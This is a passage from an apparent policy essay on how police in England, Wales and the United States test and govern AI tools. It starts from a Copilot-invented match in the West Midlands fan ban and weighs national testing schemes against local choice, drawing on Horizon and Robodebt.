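The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the mistake came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee that he had since learned the false match came from Copilot. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found several other inaccuracies in the force's case and concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias and overstated the threat from the visiting fans. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who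 retired within days.

Copilot therefore didn't cause the ban by itself. The force was looking for reasons to exclude the fans and accepted one more without checking it against West Ham's past matches, which anyone could have looked up in a minute.

A registry would not have caught the error. Its entry for Copilot might have read "drafting and research, with human review", which would have been an accurate description of most of its use. The registry could have helped afterwards, because a chief who has had to list his force's AI tools is less likely to tell Parliament that the force doesn't use any. Stored records of what officers asked Copilot would have helped more.

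Testing would have prevented the Copilot error only if it had led to a rule, such as requiring a source for every factual claim in an intelligence report, and somebody had enforced that rule. A laboratory could have found that Copilot sometimes invents events, but police leaders could already have known that about chatbots. Jones herself said at the launch that AI models "will always hallucinate". Even if a test had found one invented fact in every 200 answers, most chiefs would still have allowed Copilot for office work, and an officer would eventually have received one of those invented facts.

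The August course includes a rule that officers must not use Copilot for material that forms part of the "evidential process" without specific approval. This should help in criminal cases, but it might not have covered the West Midlands case, because a briefing on football fans for a safety group is arguably not evidence.

Other recent allegations concern how officers use AI. In June, Derbyshire's police opened a criminal investigation into claims that an officer had used AI to create evidence in several cases, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). By October, the police watchdog was investigating a senior officer in the same force over alleged gross misconduct, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports. If the allegations are true, a higher accuracy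 score for the software would not have prevented the conduct.

A national purchase can also spread a tool before anyone has tested it nationally. Forces can get Copilot through a national agreement for Microsoft's office software, so it reached them much as Axon's AI reached Kennewick.

### What the American proposals would bind

American police have several proposals for coordination but no equivalent of PoliceAI.

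The most useful proposal for a small department is in the memo by the Federation of American Scientists. Under it, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, would first develop a way to measure whether AI-drafted reports are accurate and complete. It would then test every new product and major update and send the results to all agencies. The institute would also fund research on how to train officers to edit AI text, and report to Congress each year on how police were using it.

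The memo compares this with NIST's voluntary tests of face recognition, which Clearview skipped until 2021. The National Institute of Justice could avoid that problem by buying the products like any other customer. Updates are a harder problem, since a vendor might replace the model without telling anyone, or might not consider the change "major". The institute could check for such changes by running the same recordings through each product every month.

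The National Policing Institute instead wants police leaders to write a national strategy for preparing agencies to use AI, covering their data, governance, staff training, accountability and relations with the public. The institute would train purchasing staff first, because they negotiate the contracts. This is sensible advice for a city about to sign a nine-year deal, but even a fully prepared department of 20 officers would still not know how often its software makes things up. The strategy also doesn't exist yet, and the institute describes it as "not a federal mandate".

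According to an account from the institute's meeting in San Francisco, one agency examined the data behind a vendor's claims of success and found a fundamental flaw in the method. The institute's brief names neither the agency nor the vendor, so the vendor's other customers can't use the finding.

In 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, published a framework with five phases, from checking whether an agency is ready for a tool to monitoring the tool in use. The framework sets out questions for an agency to ask, but an agency with one computer contractor may have nobody to find the answers.

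Georgia's technology authority runs a laboratory where state agencies can test AI before using it. The state also requires these agencies to classify each use of AI as low, medium or high risk. Cities and transit authorities have asked to use the laboratory too, and it is expanding because demand exceeded its capacity.

| Scheme | What it would provide | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Justice testing | Results for each product and major update | Nobody outside the Justice Department |
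| National Policing Institute strategy | A plan for preparing agencies | Nobody |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | A five-phase guide to choosing and monitoring a tool | Nobody |
| Georgia's laboratory and risk classes | A place to test, and a duty to classify risks | State agencies |
| PoliceAI | Tests, pilots, funding and a registry | Forces are expected to fill in the registry but can ignore the tests |

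The American proposals are voluntary for local police partly because Congress cannot simply order local police to adopt them. State legislatures can, as California's did with its rule on first drafts. A state could open a laboratory like Georgia's to its police departments and require them to use it for high-risk tools.

Publishing test results for agencies to use voluntarily would also help less in America than in England and Wales. The average English or Welsh force has more than 3,000 officers and can employ somebody to read a technical evaluation. Most American agencies have fewer than 25 officers, so the National Institute of Justice would have to give them something much simpler, perhaps a page listing what a product gets wrong and which cases it shouldn't be used for.

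### The case for local choice

Defenders of local choice can reasonably argue that agencies deciding separately can try different things and copy what works. These agencies answer to the people they police, and they can drop a bad tool without anybody's permission. A terrible choice by one agency also leaves the others unharmed, while a national body's mistake affects them all.

The part about experiments goes back at least to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory without putting the rest of the country at risk. Some of the best evidence on police AI did come from local initiative. Manchester ran its trial of Draft One because people there wanted to know whether it worked. In England, Kent Police set up their own Copilot project, described by the College of Policing, and the government then picked them as a partner for a national Copilot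 centre. (Microsoft is the other partner. It sells Copilot, so forces should look elsewhere for a verdict on whether Copilot is any good.)

But an agency that tries a tool doesn't necessarily test it. In New Jersey, officers in Mount Holly and Eastampton draft reports with AI, while police elsewhere in the state wait for regulations and proof that it works, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). Waiting for that proof makes sense only if someone is measuring the results in Mount Holly. Thousands of agencies have bought some kind of AI tool, but they have produced only one randomised trial of whether AI-drafted reports save time.

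Some local successes are also hard to copy. A deputy at one agency built a transcription tool in two weekends. The National Policing Institute kept the speakers at its meeting anonymous, but a case study in the same brief identifies the agency as the San Diego County Sheriff's Office, so other sheriffs can ask about the tool. That office, however, hired a machine-learning engineer around 2019 and has a technology team of about 80 people, more than three times the size of most American police agencies.

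Britain also has some local accountability. In November 2026 Cambridgeshire announced a panel of independent experts to examine its police force's use of AI (Elworthy, 2026, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*). Local people are well placed to judge whether they want facial recognition vans in their town centre, but much less able to find out how often a language model misquotes witnesses.

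In the West Midlands, the local safety group accepted the police's advice. Establishing where the fictitious football match came from took a parliamentary committee, a national inspectorate and a great deal of press attention. The people most affected were visiting fans, who had no vote in Birmingham. Local accountability works poorly for outsiders, such as visiting football supporters or drivers passing a plate reader.

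The strongest part of the argument for local choice is probably that communities can leave. Hundreds cancelled Flock contracts without waiting for the federal government, and a national programme would have been much harder to stop. But communities need a reason to leave, and while residents could see Flock's cameras and read its logs, they can't see a wrong sentence in someone else's police report. Contracts that last nine or ten years and bundle AI with cameras and Tasers also make leaving harder.

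### Horizon and Robodebt

The fear of one big failure has good historical support. From 1999 Britain's Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of the people who ran its branches, mostly based on Horizon's figures. Many had called the helpline, where staff told them nobody else was having the problem. A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

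Australia's Robodebt scheme began in the mid-2010s and looked for welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would treat them as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and send them a bill. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019.

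No single town could have done as much damage as Horizon did. Anyone who wants to put one AI system in every police force should have to explain why it won't do similar harm.

Neither scandal is a good argument against shared testing. Both systems needed a tester who could publish the results and had nothing to lose by doing so. The Post Office received complaints from all over the country, which a small police department does not, but it was also the prosecutor and had strong reason to defend the system. In the Robodebt case, the Australian government designed the formula, sent the bills and collected the money. An outside tester who worked through a few dozen cases by hand would have found the flaw in a day or two.

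Buying AI tools separately doesn't give police agencies much protection against failing in the same way, because so many products share a model. Local choice limits the damage from a bad contract or policy much better than the damage from a bad model.

Central projects can also fail because they are never completed. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) notes that attempts to modernise the Police National Database, which British forces share, were abandoned because they did not meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality.

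### Shared tests, local decisions

The Federation of American Scientists memo and PoliceAI share a compromise in which a national body tests AI tools and local chiefs decide whether to use them. This keeps most of the benefits of local choice. A town can still refuse a tool that passed, over cost or privacy, and can still run its own trial. It no longer has to do the testing itself, which was the job it did worst.

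The compromise depends on a tester with no stake in the results, and PoliceAI's design is weak on this point. It can reasonably be called independent of the vendors because it doesn't sell software, but it also has the job of getting AI into all 43 forces and saving six million hours a year. The head of the College of Policing, Andy Marsh, wants tools tested rigorously and then spread "like wildfire". Staff who have to deliver the savings may find it awkward to publish a test showing that a tool saves nothing. NIST is a better model because it has no target for how many police forces use face recognition. The Northumbria team has recommended independent national evaluation of AI tools, and PoliceAI could get closer to that by paying a university to run the tests and agreeing beforehand to publish the results, whatever they are.

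National approval of a tool could also make local checking worse. The Northumbria team warns that people may relax their checks as a tool gets more accurate, according to Police Professional. A sergeant who knows that a national laboratory approved the software has another reason to skim its output. PoliceAI should therefore publish the errors it found, with examples, and not just a list of approved products.

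Some police chiefs may also ignore the test results. Statewatch reports that William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, said his office found "no evidence" of forces following an existing national model for deciding what technology to buy. If forces treat PoliceAI's tests the same way, the tests will mostly help those that were already careful.

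The British civil-liberties group Liberty, in its petition *Demand Limits on Police AI*, calls for mandatory independent testing before police use any AI system on communities, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a regulator with the power to enforce the rules. This seems justified for software that writes witness statements or police reports, because the people harmed by its errors have no say in buying it. Requiring independent testing for every use of AI would be excessive. A force shouldn't have to wait months for a laboratory to approve a program that schedules holidays, and long delays might lead officers to use chatbots on their own phones. Georgia's risk classes could help decide which systems need testing, provided that someone other than the buyer can check the classification.

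Britain may be moving away from the compromise in the other direction. In July the Home Office accepted a recommendation to buy police technology centrally, through a planned National Police Service that would also absorb PoliceAI. Buying together should get forces better prices and stronger contracts. But a chief's right to refuse the national product means less if the force must then pay for another one alone. PoliceAI would also be part of the organisation that buys the products it tests, which is uncomfortably close to the Post Office's position.

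The Home Affairs Committee opened its inquiry on 25 November and has asked how the government should balance national direction with local flexibility. Because PoliceAI is funded by a Home Office grant and needed no new law, ministers could still change its design fairly easily, and a home secretary could end it by letting the grant lapse. The Starmer government, which created PoliceAI, has already left office.
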